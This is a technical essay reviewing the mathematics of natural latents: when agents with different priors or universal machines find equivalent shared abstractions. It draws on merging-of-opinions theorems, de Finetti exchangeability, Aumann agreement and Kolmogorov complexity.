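*Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* also suggests building the theory around a single distribution, the environment's true one. Both agents would look for latents that are, as far as they can tell, natural over that distribution. Wentworth expected the result to have a "Fristonian flavor", after Karl Friston, a neuroscientist who describes the brain as working to reduce its own surprise.

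If both latents are natural over the true distribution, the ordinary theorem applies and the agents' opinions no longer matter. But neither agent can check this condition. If the channel in fact copies, Bob's empty latent has a mediation error of a million bits, while he calculates an error of a billionth of a bit. Being close to the truth in KL divergence doesn't prevent this, since Bob is only 50 bits from it. The proposal works for agents who have already learned enough to judge their latents correctly, but agents who still disagree would first have to settle which of them is right.

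### A bound for resampled latents

In July 2024 Wentworth added a positive result to the post, about latents that both agents construct by the same recipe. *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* draws new values for all the observables at once, each conditional on the original values of the others, and uses the set of new values, X′, as the latent. It argues that, for three or more observables, if any latent is natural to within some error, X′ is natural to within a fixed multiple of that error.

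Suppose Alice resamples with her probabilities and Bob with his. For n observables, the bound is

E[D(P(X′ | X) ‖ Q(X′ | X))] ≤ n × D(P‖Q),

where the average on the left is over the data that Alice expects. The proof has three steps:

1. Given the data, each agent draws the n new values independently, so the divergence between their latents is the sum of n divergences, one for each observable.
2. By the chain rule, D(P‖Q) equals the divergence between the agents' predictions for all the observables except Xi, plus the average divergence between their predictions for Xi given the rest. Neither part can be negative, so the second part is at most D(P‖Q).
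3. The second part is exactly what Xi′ contributes to the sum in step 1, so the n contributions add up to at most n × D(P‖Q).

The channel has two observables and a divergence of 50 bits, which gives a bound of 100 bits. Both agents assign the same probabilities to X1 alone and to X2 alone, so step 2 discards nothing and the divergence between the latents is the full 100 bits.

Wentworth called the bound mediocre because of the factor n, which he expected to be able to reduce. A variation on the channel shows that no smaller factor can hold for every distribution. Suppose there are three strings, and Alice is nearly certain that the third is a checksum, with a 1 wherever the first two differ and a 0 elsewhere. Bob is nearly certain that all three are independent, and each agent again gives the other's view a probability of 2^−50. Any two of the strings look random to both agents, so each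 of the three resampled strings contributes 50 bits, for a total of 150.

Suppose instead that Alice expects three identical copies. When Bob resamples one string, he sees that the other two match and concludes that the channel copies after all. The two agents then resample in nearly the same way, and their latents differ by almost nothing, although the bound still permits a difference of 150 bits. The copies have a very good natural latent, but the checksum strings have no useful one because no single string reveals anything about the others. A much better bound may therefore exist for observables that have a good natural latent, but the post does not prove one.

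For two observables, the latents are very different even at a divergence of 100 bits. Given a matching pair, Alice's resampled strings reproduce the message. Bob resamples each string by looking only at the other, so he never notices the match, and his new strings are random noise except with probability about 2^−49. The post describes a more limited agreement, in which Alice and Bob have very different expectations about which values their latents will take, but agree to within about 100 bits on what each value implies about the observables. If Bob's resampled strings did match, he would draw the same conclusion as Alice. They almost never match, so he cannot use them to recover her message.

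### Latents that survive a change of weights

*A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution Is Natural*, a post from August 2024, takes a different approach. It examines what makes the redness of a marker the same as the redness of a car. We expect images of the two objects to look very different, but we would like a single latent, redness, to be natural for both.

Suppose we mix k distributions over the same observables, P1 to Pk, with weights α1 to αk that add up to 1. The rule for computing the latent from the observables is the same for the mixture and all its components. According to the theorem, if the latent is natural over the mixture and stays natural when the weights change, it is natural over every component.

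The result depends on the meaning of "robustly". If the errors are at most ε for every choice of weights, they are also at most ε under each component, since one choice is to give that component all the weight. The post calls this version trivial and offers a more ambitious one, which requires the errors to be at most ε at one set of weights and to have zero gradient there, so that a slight change in the weights has no first-order effect on them. From this, the post concludes that the errors under component j are at most ε/αj.

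For redundancy, this conclusion holds even without the gradient condition. The redundancy error under the mixture is an average over the data, so it splits into a weighted sum with one term per component. Each term still uses the mixture's probabilities for the latent given a single observable. Replacing these with the component's own probabilities cannot increase the term, by factorization transfer. The mixture's error is therefore at least the weighted average of the components' errors, so component j's error is at most ε/αj.

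For mediation, the conclusion is false. Let X1 and X2 be fair bits that always match under P1 and always differ under P2. In an equal mixture of P1 and P2, the bits are independent, so a constant latent has no error of either kind. The gradient is also zero, because the error can't be negative and so is at its minimum. But under P1 or P2 alone, one bit determines the other, so the constant latent has a mediation error of 1 bit. The proof applies an inequality inside an average over one component, and the next line wrongly treats each resulting term as an average over its own component.

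The gradient condition does give a weaker bound. Under every component, the average log-ratio of the mixture P to its factorised form equals ε. The divergence of component Pj from that factorised form is therefore ε + D(Pj‖P), and D(Pj‖P) is at most log₂(1/αj) because P contains Pj with weight αj. The factorised form satisfies mediation exactly, so by factorization transfer the mediation error under Pj is at most ε + log₂(1/αj). In the two-bit example, this bound is 0 + 1 = 1 bit, which equals the true error.

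The simple version is more useful for agents with different priors. Suppose several agents consider the same k hypotheses about the observables and disagree only about how likely each one is. Each agent's predictive distribution is then a mixture of the same components, weighted by that agent's prior. Suppose also that Alice's and Bob's latents are both deterministic, and that each is natural to within ε under every choice of weights. The ordinary translation theorem then applies under Alice's predictions and under Bob's, and in both cases each latent leaves at most 3ε bits of uncertainty about the other. The agents' predictions no longer need to agree, because both latents satisfy the theorem's conditions under every agent's predictions.

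The agents also don't have to check every set of weights on the hypotheses. Learning which of the k hypotheses is correct provides at most log₂ k bits of information, so a latent that is natural to within ε under each hypothesis is natural to within ε + log₂ k under any mixture of them.

For the channel, this test excludes both of the original latents. X1 fails under scrambling and the empty latent fails under copying, each by a million bits. M passes, since its errors are nearly zero under either hypothesis alone and at most 1 bit under any mixture. The maximum occurs when copying and scrambling are equally likely, so that someone who sees one string has no reason to expect a match more than a mismatch. Any two latents that are natural to within 1 bit under every choice of weights leave at most 3 bits of uncertainty about each other, compared with a million bits in the counterexample.

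A commenter applied the same idea to images of red cars and red apples. If 99% of the images show cars, the natural latent over the collection will be mostly the concept of a car, with a little noise from the apples. Someone who expects mostly apples will find a latent that is mostly about apples. Only features common to both, such as redness, can remain natural for every proportion of cars to apples.

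The guarantee is worthwhile only when the latent carries much more than log₂ k bits. For the two bits that either match or differ, no useful latent is natural under every choice of weights. A latent must depend on the bits to explain their correlation under either hypothesis, but with equal weights the bits are independent, so a perfectly redundant latent can't depend on them. The agents must also start from the same list of hypotheses, because Alice has to test her latent even against hypotheses she considers almost impossible, and she can't test it against ones she hasn't thought of.

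## Whether shared data brings different priors to the same latent

Agents don't need to agree on probabilities if a latent is natural under every hypothesis, but few latents are. Alternatively, the agents could learn until their predictions match. Wentworth and Lorell start with two agents who "have converged" on a predictive distribution, and *Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents* assumes the same of two agents who study one spreadsheet. Whether agents with different priors would converge is an older question in probability theory.

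### The merging theorem

In 1962 David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved that the predictions of two agents who see the same data converge, as long as neither agent rules out anything the other allows. Let P and Q be the agents' distributions over infinite sequences of observations. Q is absolutely continuous with respect to P if every event with probability zero under P also has probability zero under Q. In that case, the total variation distance between the agents' predictions for the entire future goes to zero with probability 1 under Q as the number of shared observations grows. If P is also absolutely continuous with respect to Q, both agents assign probability 1 to this convergence.

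The proof in QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* follows the likelihood ratio Zₙ, which is Q's probability for the first n observations divided by P's.

1. Absolute continuity ensures that, with probability 1 under Q, Zₙ settles down to a finite limit Z that is greater than zero.
2. The distance dₙ equals P's average of |Z − Zₙ|, given the data so far, divided by 2Zₙ.
3. As Zₙ settles, the numerator goes to zero and the denominator does not, so dₙ goes to zero.

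The data therefore contain only limited evidence for one agent over the other. Once the agents have seen nearly all of that evidence, later data can favour neither by much, so their predictions must be nearly the same.

A version of the translation theorem still holds when agents disagree slightly in total variation, the same distance the merging theorem uses, so enough merging rules out a tiny-mixtures failure. But the merging theorem concerns only predictions. Alice's coin and Bob's original urn give identical predictions from the start, and their latents still differ. Even after merging, the translation theorem applies only if the latents are natural.

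### Slow merging and permanent disagreement

The theorem gives no rate of convergence. QuantEcon illustrates this with Beta priors, a standard family of priors over a coin's bias. An agent with the prior Beta(*a*, *b*) initially gives heads a probability of *a*/(*a* + *b*), and makes the same predictions as a Pólya urn that starts with *a* blue balls and *b* red ones. Alice's uniform prior is Beta(1, 1). A sceptic with Beta(1, 8) and an optimist with Beta(8, 1) initially give heads probabilities of 11% and 89%. In one simulated run of 600 flips, the distance between them fell from 0.99 to 0.23. A second simulation drew each coin's bias from the sceptic's prior, and the average distance was still 0.49 after 500 flips and 0.30 after 2,000. The slowest runs had biases below 0.004, where the optimist's prior puts almost no probability.

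The agents' forecasts of the next flip converge faster than their forecasts of the whole future. The gap between their next-flip forecasts shrinks as 1/n, but each agent's uncertainty about the bias shrinks only as 1/√n. The distance between their forecasts of the whole future depends on the ratio of that gap to the uncertainty, so it also shrinks as 1/√n.

If the agents' supports differ, their forecasts may never merge. Suppose one agent is certain that a coin's bias is 0.30 and another that it is 0.75. Their forecasts for the next flip always differ by 0.45, and the distance between their forecasts for the whole future is always 1, because they give probability 1 to different long-run frequencies. That distance can stay at 1 even when forecasts for single observations converge. This happens if Alice expects every reading of an instrument to have mean 0 and Bob expects the mth to have mean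 2/√m. If Bob instead expects the mth to have mean 2/m, their forecasts merge.

Nielsen and Stewart, in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, generalise the theorem to partial overlap. They write P as a mixture, with weight δ on a part that is absolutely continuous with respect to Q and weight 1 − δ on a part that Q rules out. If Q can be conditioned on any finite data that P can, then P gives probability δ to merging and 1 − δ to polarising (the distance going to 1). Suppose Alice gives 10% probability to a coin that repeats its last result 90% of the time. Bob rules out such a coin, and Alice otherwise agrees with him. Bob is then certain that they will merge, while Alice gives a 10% chance that they will polarise.

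Nielsen and Stewart argue that rationality does not require absolute continuity, since in large spaces no single distribution gives positive probability to every event that any other distribution does. I see no good reply to this in general. But agents who want to compare latents over two finite batches need less than the theorem provides. *Compatible measures and merging* (1996) studies a weaker kind of merging that concerns only the near future. In QuantEcon's example, a coin has a bias of exactly 0.65. An agent with a smooth prior gives probability zero to that long-run frequency, so the distance between its forecast of the whole future and the truth stays at 1, but its forecasts of the next flip still become accurate.

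### How much convergence shows

Many Bayesians have relied on such theorems to answer the charge that their method is too subjective. If evidence eventually overrides the prior, it matters less that the prior was a personal choice. Critics reply that the theorems show only what agents expect. An agent assigns probability 1 to converging on the truth but may still fail to converge.

Belot (2013), in *Bayesian Orgulity*, considers this confidence a defect. Suppose an agent sees a binary sequence one bit at a time and wants to know whether the whole sequence is periodic. Any finite stretch is compatible with either answer. Belot calls an agent open-minded if, whatever the data so far, some continuation would raise its probability of "periodic" to at least one half and another would lower it below one half. For any such agent, we can build a sequence that alternately raises and lowers this probability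 forever, so the agent never settles on an answer. In a topological sense, almost all sequences have this effect. Yet the agent must assign them total probability zero, and Belot objects that this forbids reasonable modesty.

Simon Huttegger first replied, in *Bayesian Convergence to the Truth and the Metaphysics of Possible Worlds* (2015), that the worry largely disappears if we read the theorem as a claim about a large but finite number of observations. *Rethinking Convergence to the Truth* (2022) develops a version of probability theory with infinitely small and infinitely large numbers. In this version, an agent can assign a real, positive probability to not converging on hypotheses that finite evidence cannot approximate. The same treatment applies to merging.

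*Bayesian Humility* instead drops countable additivity, the rule that the probabilities of infinitely many exclusive events add up to the probability that one of them occurs. Agents can then doubt that they will converge. But dropping the rule also makes shared latents harder to guarantee, because *Merging and Testing Opinions* (Pomatto, Al-Najjar and Sandroni, 2014) shows that without it some agents with compatible initial opinions disagree forever.

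The periodic sequence matters little for natural latents, because a natural latent over two finite batches must be readable from either one and so can't be a hypothesis that finite data never settle. Two other cases on Belot's list matter more. In the first, an observation has infinitely many possible values, and most priors fail to converge for most hypotheses, even if they rule out no region of the hypothesis space. Full support therefore gives little assurance of convergence for agents who model something as rich as text. In the second, we see a coin's flips but not its denomination. Agents can learn the bias from the flips but never whether the coin is a nickel or a dime, so two agents' predictions can merge completely while they disagree about the denomination as much as they did at the start.

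### A latent common to every exchangeable prior

For coin flips, the agents can share a latent long before they merge. A sequence is exchangeable for an agent who gives the same probability to every reordering of the same results. Bruno de Finetti's theorem, as lecture notes from Imperial College London state it, is that for any infinite exchangeable sequence of 0s and 1s there is a distribution F over a number θ such that

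P(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∫ θᵏ(1−θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ dF(θ),

where k is the number of 1s. With probability 1, θ is the long-run frequency of 1s.

The formula makes the flips independent given θ, so θ mediates exactly. By the law of large numbers, the frequency in any infinite subsequence chosen in advance is also θ. If X1 is the odd-numbered flips and X2 the even-numbered ones, each determines θ, so θ is an exact natural latent.

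θ is computed by taking the limiting frequency, whatever F is. Agents with different exchangeable priors therefore share the same latent, defined by the same function of the observables, however much they disagree about its value. This includes Bob, whose urn has no fixed bias. His θ is the long-run proportion of blue balls in the urn.

### Two priors and 1,000 flips

Suppose Alice's prior is Beta(1, 1) and Bob's is Beta(30, 10), which corresponds to an urn with 30 blue balls and 10 red ones. Alice assigns a probability of 1 in 2 to the long-run frequency of heads being below 0.5, and Bob assigns it about 1 in 1,900. They then watch 1,000 flips, and 600 land heads. We update a Beta prior by adding the number of heads to its first parameter and the number of tails to its second, so Alice now has Beta(601, 401) and Bob has Beta(630, 410).

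| Quantity | Before the flips | After the flips |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's probability of heads next | 0.500 | 0.600 |
| Bob's probability of heads next | 0.750 | 0.606 |
| Total variation distance over the whole future | 0.69 | 0.15 |
| KL divergence of Alice's predictions from Bob's, in bits | 22.3 | 0.11 |
| KL divergence of Bob's predictions from Alice's, in bits | 1.9 | 0.11 |
| Bits shared by the next two batches of 1,000 (Alice, Bob) | 3.9, 1.9 | 0.21, 0.20 |
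| Redundancy error of θ for each of those batches, in bits (Alice, Bob) | 0.50, 0.49 | 0.29, 0.29 |

The redundancy errors are in their stochastic form. The mediation error of θ is zero throughout, for both agents.

The forecasts for the next flip now differ by 0.006. It would take about 250,000 flips for the distance between the forecasts for the whole future to fall below 0.01. No number of flips would show conclusively whose prior was better. If the frequency stays at 60%, the evidence in Alice's favour levels off at about 0.7 bits.

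The last two rows show that relying on convergence is difficult because, by the time the agents agree, the latent has little left to explain. As the agents learn θ, each new batch adds little to what they already know, so later batches have less in common. After 1,000 flips, the next two batches share only 0.2 bits, which is less than the redundancy error of θ.

The spreadsheet in *Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents* avoids this problem because each row is a fresh sample, so the latent can vary from row to row and remain useful after predictions converge. Suppose each row is a new coin machine with its own bias, and the two columns are its two batches. From many rows, Alice and Bob learn how biases vary among machines, and their predictions for the next machine converge. They still don't know that machine's bias, so its batches may continue to share several bits of information.

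### Priors that break the result

The shared latent depends on exchangeability. Suppose Bob is certain that each flip has a 90% chance of matching the previous one, and he otherwise favours neither heads nor tails. He is then sure that the long-run frequency is one half, so θ is a constant and cannot account for the 0.531 bits of mutual information between neighbouring flips in his model. His simplest mediator between two successive batches is the last flip of the first batch, which Alice has no reason to single out.

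*Exchangeable Processes* shows that a process whose probabilities don't change over time is exchangeable if and only if the agent's predictions depend only on how often each result has occurred. Bob fails this test because he gives heads a 10% probability after heads, heads, tails and 90% after tails, heads, heads. Some departures from exchangeability are less damaging. *De Finetti’s theorem and related results for infinite weighted exchangeable sequences* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2024) extends the theorem to sequences in which known weights alter the distribution of each observation.

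Dogmatic priors cause a different failure. If Bob is certain that the bias is 0.75, the flips are independent under his prior as well as exchangeable. A constant is therefore a perfect natural latent for him, and no number of flips will give him a reason to replace it. He could still compute Alice's θ, but he expects it always to be 0.75.

A finite sequence can also be exchangeable without having such a latent. If we draw both balls from an urn that holds one blue and one red, either order is equally likely, but the second ball is always the other color. Draws that are independent given a hidden frequency could not produce that pattern.

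### The two channels again

*Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents* suggests using experiments to settle disagreements like the 50-bit one between Alice, who expects the channel to copy, and Bob, who expects it to scramble. Whether this works depends on what stays the same from one use of the channel to the next.

Suppose the channel's type never changes, and the strings match on its first use. A match is 2^1,000,000 times as likely if the channel copies, so Bob's odds in favour of copying rise from 2^−50 to 2^999,950. The first 50 matching bits bring him to even odds, and the next 50 make him as confident as Alice was at the start. If the strings differ instead, Alice's probability for copying drops to zero, because a copying channel copies without error. Either way, after a single use, their predictions for the next one are almost identical.

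The KL divergence leads to the same conclusion. Alice's predictions can diverge from Bob's by at most 50 bits in total over any number of uses, and the first use accounts for practically all of that. After a match, Bob calculates that his empty latent has a mediation error of a million bits, and X1 becomes an excellent natural latent for him as well.

This is de Finetti's pattern with two types of channel instead of a range of biases. The uses are independent given the type, and any single use reveals the type except when scrambled strings happen to match. The type is therefore a natural latent over repeated uses for both agents from the beginning, but Bob at first lacks a latent for the message within each use.

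The reply fails for a one-off event. If the channel will carry one pair of strings and then be scrapped, the only experiment is the event itself. The agents disagree and Bob has no counterpart to Alice's latent until they see the strings, at which point a latent has nothing left to predict. This is less of a problem when the event comes in parts. For example, if the agents could read the strings bit by bit, the first 100 bits would settle the type and leave 999,900 to predict.

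Repeated use of the channel doesn't help either if nothing persists from one use to the next. Suppose Alice and Bob are both certain that the channel chooses independently each time whether to copy, but Alice is certain that it copies with probability 1 − 2^−50 and Bob is certain that the probability is 2^−50. A match gives Bob no reason to expect another, so he treats each one as a fluke. The divergence grows by 50 bits with every use. An observer who thought both views plausible would favor Alice's after a few matches, but Bob would not, because he has ruled her view out.

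### Agents who have seen different data

So far, the agents have seen the same data and treated them as certain. *Merging of Opinions and Probability Kinematics* (Huttegger, 2015) examines agents whose evidence is uncertain, and Nielsen and Stewart cite a class of cases from that paper in which disagreement persists. More often, people have seen different data.

Robert Aumann's 1976 agreement theorem covers agents with the same prior but different information. If their probabilities for an event are common knowledge, meaning that each knows them, knows that the other knows them, and so on, the probabilities must be equal. Suppose Alice's probability is a and Bob's is b, and let M be everything that is common knowledge between them. Alice would assign probability a whatever she had privately seen within M, so averaging over those possibilities shows that the event's probability given M is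 a. The same reasoning for Bob shows that it is b. Since they share a prior, these are the same conditional probability, so a = b.

Suppose Alice and Bob both start from a Beta(1, 1) prior on a coin's bias θ and watch separate runs of 1,000 flips of that coin. Alice sees 600 heads and Bob sees 560, so they forecast 0.600 and 0.560. Because both already use θ, each can work out how many heads the other saw from the other's forecast alone, provided they know how many flips the other saw. Both can then move to the pooled figure of 0.580.

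If the two runs had 500 flips in common, with 310 heads, there are only 1,500 distinct flips, with 850 heads, and the right forecast is 0.567. The agents' original forecasts are the same with or without this overlap, so to reach the right forecast they must also know which flips they share. The commenter on *Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents* who proposed partly shared spreadsheets added that neither agent would know which of its information the other already has.

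The theorem's last step fails when the priors differ. If Bob starts from Beta(30, 10) and each knows the other's prior, they can still work out each other's counts. But after pooling the counts, Alice forecasts 0.580 and Bob forecasts 0.583, and neither has any further reason to change their forecast.

Another commenter suggested relaxing Aumann's theorem to say that posteriors differ by no more than the priors did. An example from Nielsen and Stewart shows that this is false for single events. One agent gives a proposition G a probability of 0.1 and another gives it 0.9. Both consider a coin fair and unrelated to G, so both give a probability of one half to the statement "G is true and the coin lands heads, or G is false and it lands tails". After they see heads, one gives that statement 0.1 and the other gives it 0.9. In another of Nielsen and Stewart's examples, the total variation distance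 between the agents' probabilities over all events rises from 0.29 to 0.33. Someone replied to the commenter that tiny mixtures are a further obstacle and recommended universal priors instead.

Aumann's theorem also assumes that both agents can describe the event in question. The first commenter gave the example of explaining a post about natural latents to a cat, which would not know that reading is possible even if it trusted you that the post was important. A deterministic latent is a function of the observables, so if Alice and Bob have the same observables, she can always specify her latent in terms he understands, even if he has never had a use for it. In the channel example, she can ask for his probability that the second string will equal the first, and he can answer 2^−50. If her latent depends on spreadsheet columns that Bob has never seen, she has to explain those columns first.

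## Agents whose priors are over programs

In comments on their 2025 paper, Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that their theorems can fail when two agents' predictions agree only approximately, but add that "the Solomonoff version" is robust. That version appeared in July 2024 in *A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar*. It replaces random variables with fixed bit strings that both agents have seen, and entropies with program lengths.

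The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and stops, on some chosen universal machine. A string of a million zeros has very low complexity. K(x) can't be much more than the length of x because, as *Algorithmic Information Theory* (2015) notes, a program can always quote the string and print it. Most strings have no program much shorter than themselves. The conditional complexity K(x | y) is the length of the shortest program that prints x when given y. The universal prior gives a program of L bits a weight of 2^−L, which is the probability of producing that program by tossing a coin for each bit. A string x then gets a probability of about 2^−K(x), so each extra bit of complexity roughly halves its probability.

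### Mediation and redundancy for strings

The observables are now strings x1, x2 and so on. A latent is a string Λ, and each observable has its own remainder φi, so that the machine prints xi when given Λ and φi. The two conditions become:

- Mediation: Λ and all the remainders together are within ε bits of the shortest description of this form for the whole data set.
- Redundancy: for each observable xi, Λ and some remainder are within ε′ bits of the shortest description of xi alone. This remainder need not be the one used for mediation.

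Suppose x1 and x2 both begin with the same million random bits, s, and each continues with a million random bits of its own. The shortest description of the pair takes 3 million bits, and each string alone takes 2 million. The shared part s is a natural latent because we can describe the pair, or either string, by first describing s, without using any extra bits. If we add the private half of x1 to the latent, it still mediates, but describing x2 with it takes 3 million bits instead of 2 million. If we remove half of s from the latent, it is still redundant, but the remainders of x1 and x2 must both include the missing half, which adds 500,000 bits to the joint description.

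The theorem covers any mediator Λ and any redund Λ′ over the same strings:

K(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ O(ε + ε′ + log K(x)),

where x is the whole data set. A short program therefore computes the redund from the mediator. If both latents are natural, a short program exists in each direction.

### Why the theorem holds

The proof follows the one for random variables, with complexities in place of entropies. It relies on the chain rule K(x, y) = K(x) + K(y | x), which holds for strings up to a logarithmic error. With two observables, it goes roughly as follows:

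1. Mediation leaves room for at most ε wasted bits in Λ, φ1 and φ2. The remainders therefore have almost nothing in common, and someone who has Λ can shorten the description of x2 by only about ε bits after seeing x1.
2. Redundancy makes Λ′ part of a nearly shortest program for x1. We can recover such a program from x1 by running all programs of the right length in parallel and watching which ones print x1. Few programs that short will do so, and it takes only about ε′ bits, plus a logarithmic term, to say which one we want. The same is true of x2.
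3. The rest follows the earlier proof. A string version of the Dangly Bit Lemma leads to two copies of Λ′ that are nearly independent given Λ, so Λ leaves almost nothing about Λ′ undetermined.

Counting the errors as in the earlier derivation gives ε + 2ε′ plus logarithmic terms. These terms arise because a program that receives two concatenated strings needs information about where the first one ends. Stating a length of a million takes about 20 bits, and most steps of the proof add a term of this kind. With n observables, specifying which one the program should print adds about n log n bits. The post does not work out the constants hidden in the O, and a commenter asked whether they depend on anything besides the universal machine.

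Twenty bits is negligible for a latent of a million bits but large for the coin machine, where Alice's two batches share 3.9 bits on average. A single logarithmic term for 2,000 flips is about 11 bits, so the string theorem guarantees nothing about her latent, even if she and Bob use the same universal machine.

### What the customer and the bartender share

In the post's story, the observables are individual drinks that both the customer and the bartender have seen. If the bar serves only vodka, each of them compresses the drinks into a latent that describes what the drinks have in common, plus some noise for each glass. The bartender makes a new drink by combining his latent with fresh noise. Since a short program converts his latent into the customer's, hers also compresses the new drink well, and the drink doesn't surprise her.

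With several kinds of drink, the agents must also agree on which drinks belong together. The post's example has eight drinks, with one natural latent over drinks 1, 2, 5 and 7, another over 3 and 4, and a third over 6 and 8. Drinks in different groups share no information. Only one such grouping is possible, because two drinks belong in the same group exactly when they share information. The post doesn't examine how well this result holds when the groups are only approximately independent. But it notes that any two drinks in a group are enough to determine the group's latent, so disagreement about a few drinks should do little harm.

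Real drinks of different kinds share information, since they are all liquids in containers. The post accounts for this by having both agents compress the drinks using background knowledge, which already covers what drinks in general have in common. The machine then includes a database of what the agents know. But the agents can use only knowledge they share, because the theorem assumes a single machine for both.

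### The cost of a different machine

Suppose Alice uses machine U and Bob uses machine V. Either machine can run the other's programs if given an interpreter first. Let c be the length in bits of the longer of the two interpreters. A string's complexity on one machine exceeds its complexity on the other by at most c. This is the invariance theorem, and it implies that neither agent gives any string more than about 2^c times the probability the other gives it.

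A footnote in *A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar* handles different machines by adding the cost of simulation to ε and ε′. A reply under *Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents* likewise adds the divergence between the agents' priors, in bits, to the errors. We can work out how often the cost enters. Let Alice's latent Λ_A mediate on U, and let Bob's latent Λ_B be redundant on V. A short program on V recovers Λ_B from x1. On U the same program also needs an interpreter, which adds up to c bits, and recovering Λ_B from x2 adds up to c bits again. Alice's mediation error stays the same because it already refers to U. The result is

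K_U(Λ_B | Λ_A) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red + 2c + logarithmic terms.

If c is 1,000 bits (125 bytes, which would be a very compact interpreter) and the other terms are small, Alice's machine needs at most about 2,000 bits to produce Bob's latent from hers. The table shows how much of Bob's latent is therefore guaranteed to come from Alice's, for latents that Alice's machine can't compress.

| Length of Bob's latent, in bits | Most that Alice's latent can leave out, in bits | Guaranteed share |
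|---|---|---|
| 500 | 500 | none |
| 2,000 | 2,000 | none |
| 20,000 | 2,000 | 90% |
| 1,000,000 | 2,000 | 99.8% |

The guarantee is strong for the million-bit latent but trivial for the 500-bit one, because a program of little more than 500 bits could contain Bob's latent verbatim, whatever Alice's was. A sharper theorem that counted the interpreter only once would still allow 1,000 bits, twice the length of the latent.

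Short latents can differ in this way. Suppose Bob's machine has a 500-bit string t built in and can print it with a command of a few bits, while Alice's machine has no such command. Both agents see two long strings that begin with t and continue with unrelated random bits. For Alice, the strings share 500 bits, and t is a natural latent. For Bob, t takes only a few bits to describe, so the empty latent is natural to within a few bits. Producing t from the empty latent takes about 500 bits on Alice's machine but only a few on Bob's, so the two latents are equivalent by his standard but not by hers. If t were instead the first 500 bits of a million-bit shared passage, Bob's latent would contain the other 999,500 bits, and the difference would hardly matter.

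Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, stresses that the order in which we choose the strings and the machines matters a great deal. If we fix two machines first, the complexities per bit on them converge as the strings get longer, but if we fix the string first, the difference between its complexities on two machines chosen afterwards "can be literally anything". So however long a latent is, some pairs of machines will give it very different complexities. A principled rule for excluding machines with odd strings built in is hard to find. *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?* (Bauwens and colleagues, 2025) reviews proposals made since 1965 for singling out better complexity functions, and shows that a stronger requirement of universality often leaves the set of such functions unchanged.

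Simulating Bob's machine on Alice's takes even more bits if each machine includes a database of what its agent has learned, because the simulation must then supply whatever relevant knowledge Bob has and Alice lacks. For two people with different educations, this could be far more than 1,000 bits. Daniel C, a master's student in applied mathematics who has commented on several of these posts, gives the example of water. We would like to say that people had the same concept of water before and after they learned that it is H2O, although the discovery changed their predictions. Daniel C considers the Solomonoff version more robust to such changes. The bound supports this view only if the relevant chemistry takes fewer bits to state than the concept of water contains.

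### Whether this version escapes tiny mixtures

In the tiny-mixtures counterexample, Alice and Bob differ by 50 bits over whether a channel copies a message or scrambles it, and their latents differ by a million bits. Suppose we build the same disagreement into two universal machines, with programs that assume copying 50 bits longer on Bob's machine and programs that assume scrambling 50 bits longer on Alice's.

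If the two strings match, Alice can describe them in about 1,000,000 bits and Bob in about 1,000,050. Describing them separately would take Bob 2,000,000 bits, so the empty latent now fails to mediate by almost a million bits on his machine too, and he needs the message as his latent, as Alice does. If the strings don't match, neither agent can use one to shorten the description of the other, and the empty latent is natural for both. In either case, the bound allows a difference of about 100 bits plus the logarithmic terms. This version therefore escapes the counterexample, as claimed.

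But universal priors alone don't guarantee equivalent natural latents. In the original counterexample, neither agent gave any pair of strings more than about 2^50 times the probability that the other did. Two universal priors meet the same condition if each machine can simulate the other using a 50-bit prefix. We could also build the counterexample from universal priors. One machine prints a random message twice, unless its input begins with 50 zeros, in which case it behaves as an ordinary universal machine. The other does the same, but prints two unrelated messages. If we treat these priors as distributions over strings that nobody has seen yet, and apply the original definitions, the natural latents again differ by about a million bits.

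The string version works because it calculates errors for the strings that occurred, instead of averaging over the strings an agent expects. Once Bob has observed a matching pair, his failure to explain it counts in full, however unlikely he thought the pair was. This is much like letting the original agents watch the channel once before comparing their latents. The string version doesn't help them translate before they watch the channel, when Alice expects a message to get through and Bob doesn't, because there are no strings yet to compress.

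### The assumption of shared strings

The complaint under *Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents* that two agents rarely have the same data applies more strongly to the string version, because it requires identical strings rather than matching predictions. *A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar* calls the assumption that both agents observe the same drinks, already divided into separate instances, its "most egregious simplification".

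The theorem can still apply when the agents' data differ somewhat. According to the post, a latent that is natural over several strings is also natural over any two of them. A reader objected that two strings might share more with each other than with the rest. The reply was that no natural latent would then exist over the full set, because one can exist only if everything that any two of the strings share is present in all of them. So if a latent is natural over x1, x2, x3 and x4, Alice can find it from x1 and x2, and Bob can find an equivalent one from x3 and x4, even though they share no strings.

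Neither agent could confirm from their own strings that such a latent exists. Suppose Alice has seen only two vodkas, both in blue glasses, and Bob has seen two in clear glasses. Her latent will include the blue glass and his will include the clear one. Each latent is natural over the drinks its owner has seen, but neither is natural over all four.

### Do such latents exist?

A reviewer who otherwise liked the result said that the main thing missing from the post was a rigorous example, or a proof that natural latents over strings exist. The reviewer proposed a way to construct them:

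1. Choose a program Λ of high complexity that always halts.
2. Choose a long random string φi for each observable.
3. Let xi be the output of Λ when given φi.

The reviewer guessed that Λ would then very probably be a natural latent over the outputs.

This needs at least one more condition. Suppose Λ prints its input but also contains a million random bits of commentary that never affect the output. Λ has a complexity of a million bits, but the outputs are unrelated random strings that contain no information about the commentary, so redundancy fails by a million bits. We can exclude such cases by requiring that a short program recovers Λ from any single output and that Λ has no description much shorter than itself.

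Each observable contains the shared passage s from the earlier example in full, and with high probability s and the two private parts have no description much shorter than their combined length. So s satisfies mediation and redundancy to within logarithmic terms, which shows that natural latents over strings exist. It is harder to establish whether they exist for data such as photographs of drinks, where the post relies on background knowledge to remove everything that would violate either condition.

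The reviewer also doubted that compression alone explains how people form categories. People pay more attention to features that matter to their decisions, so agents with different preferences may find different categories useful. The theorem does not represent preferences. The reviewer suggested that rate-distortion theory, which studies compression when some errors matter more than others, might supply part of what is missing.

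### Uncomputable priors and computable agents

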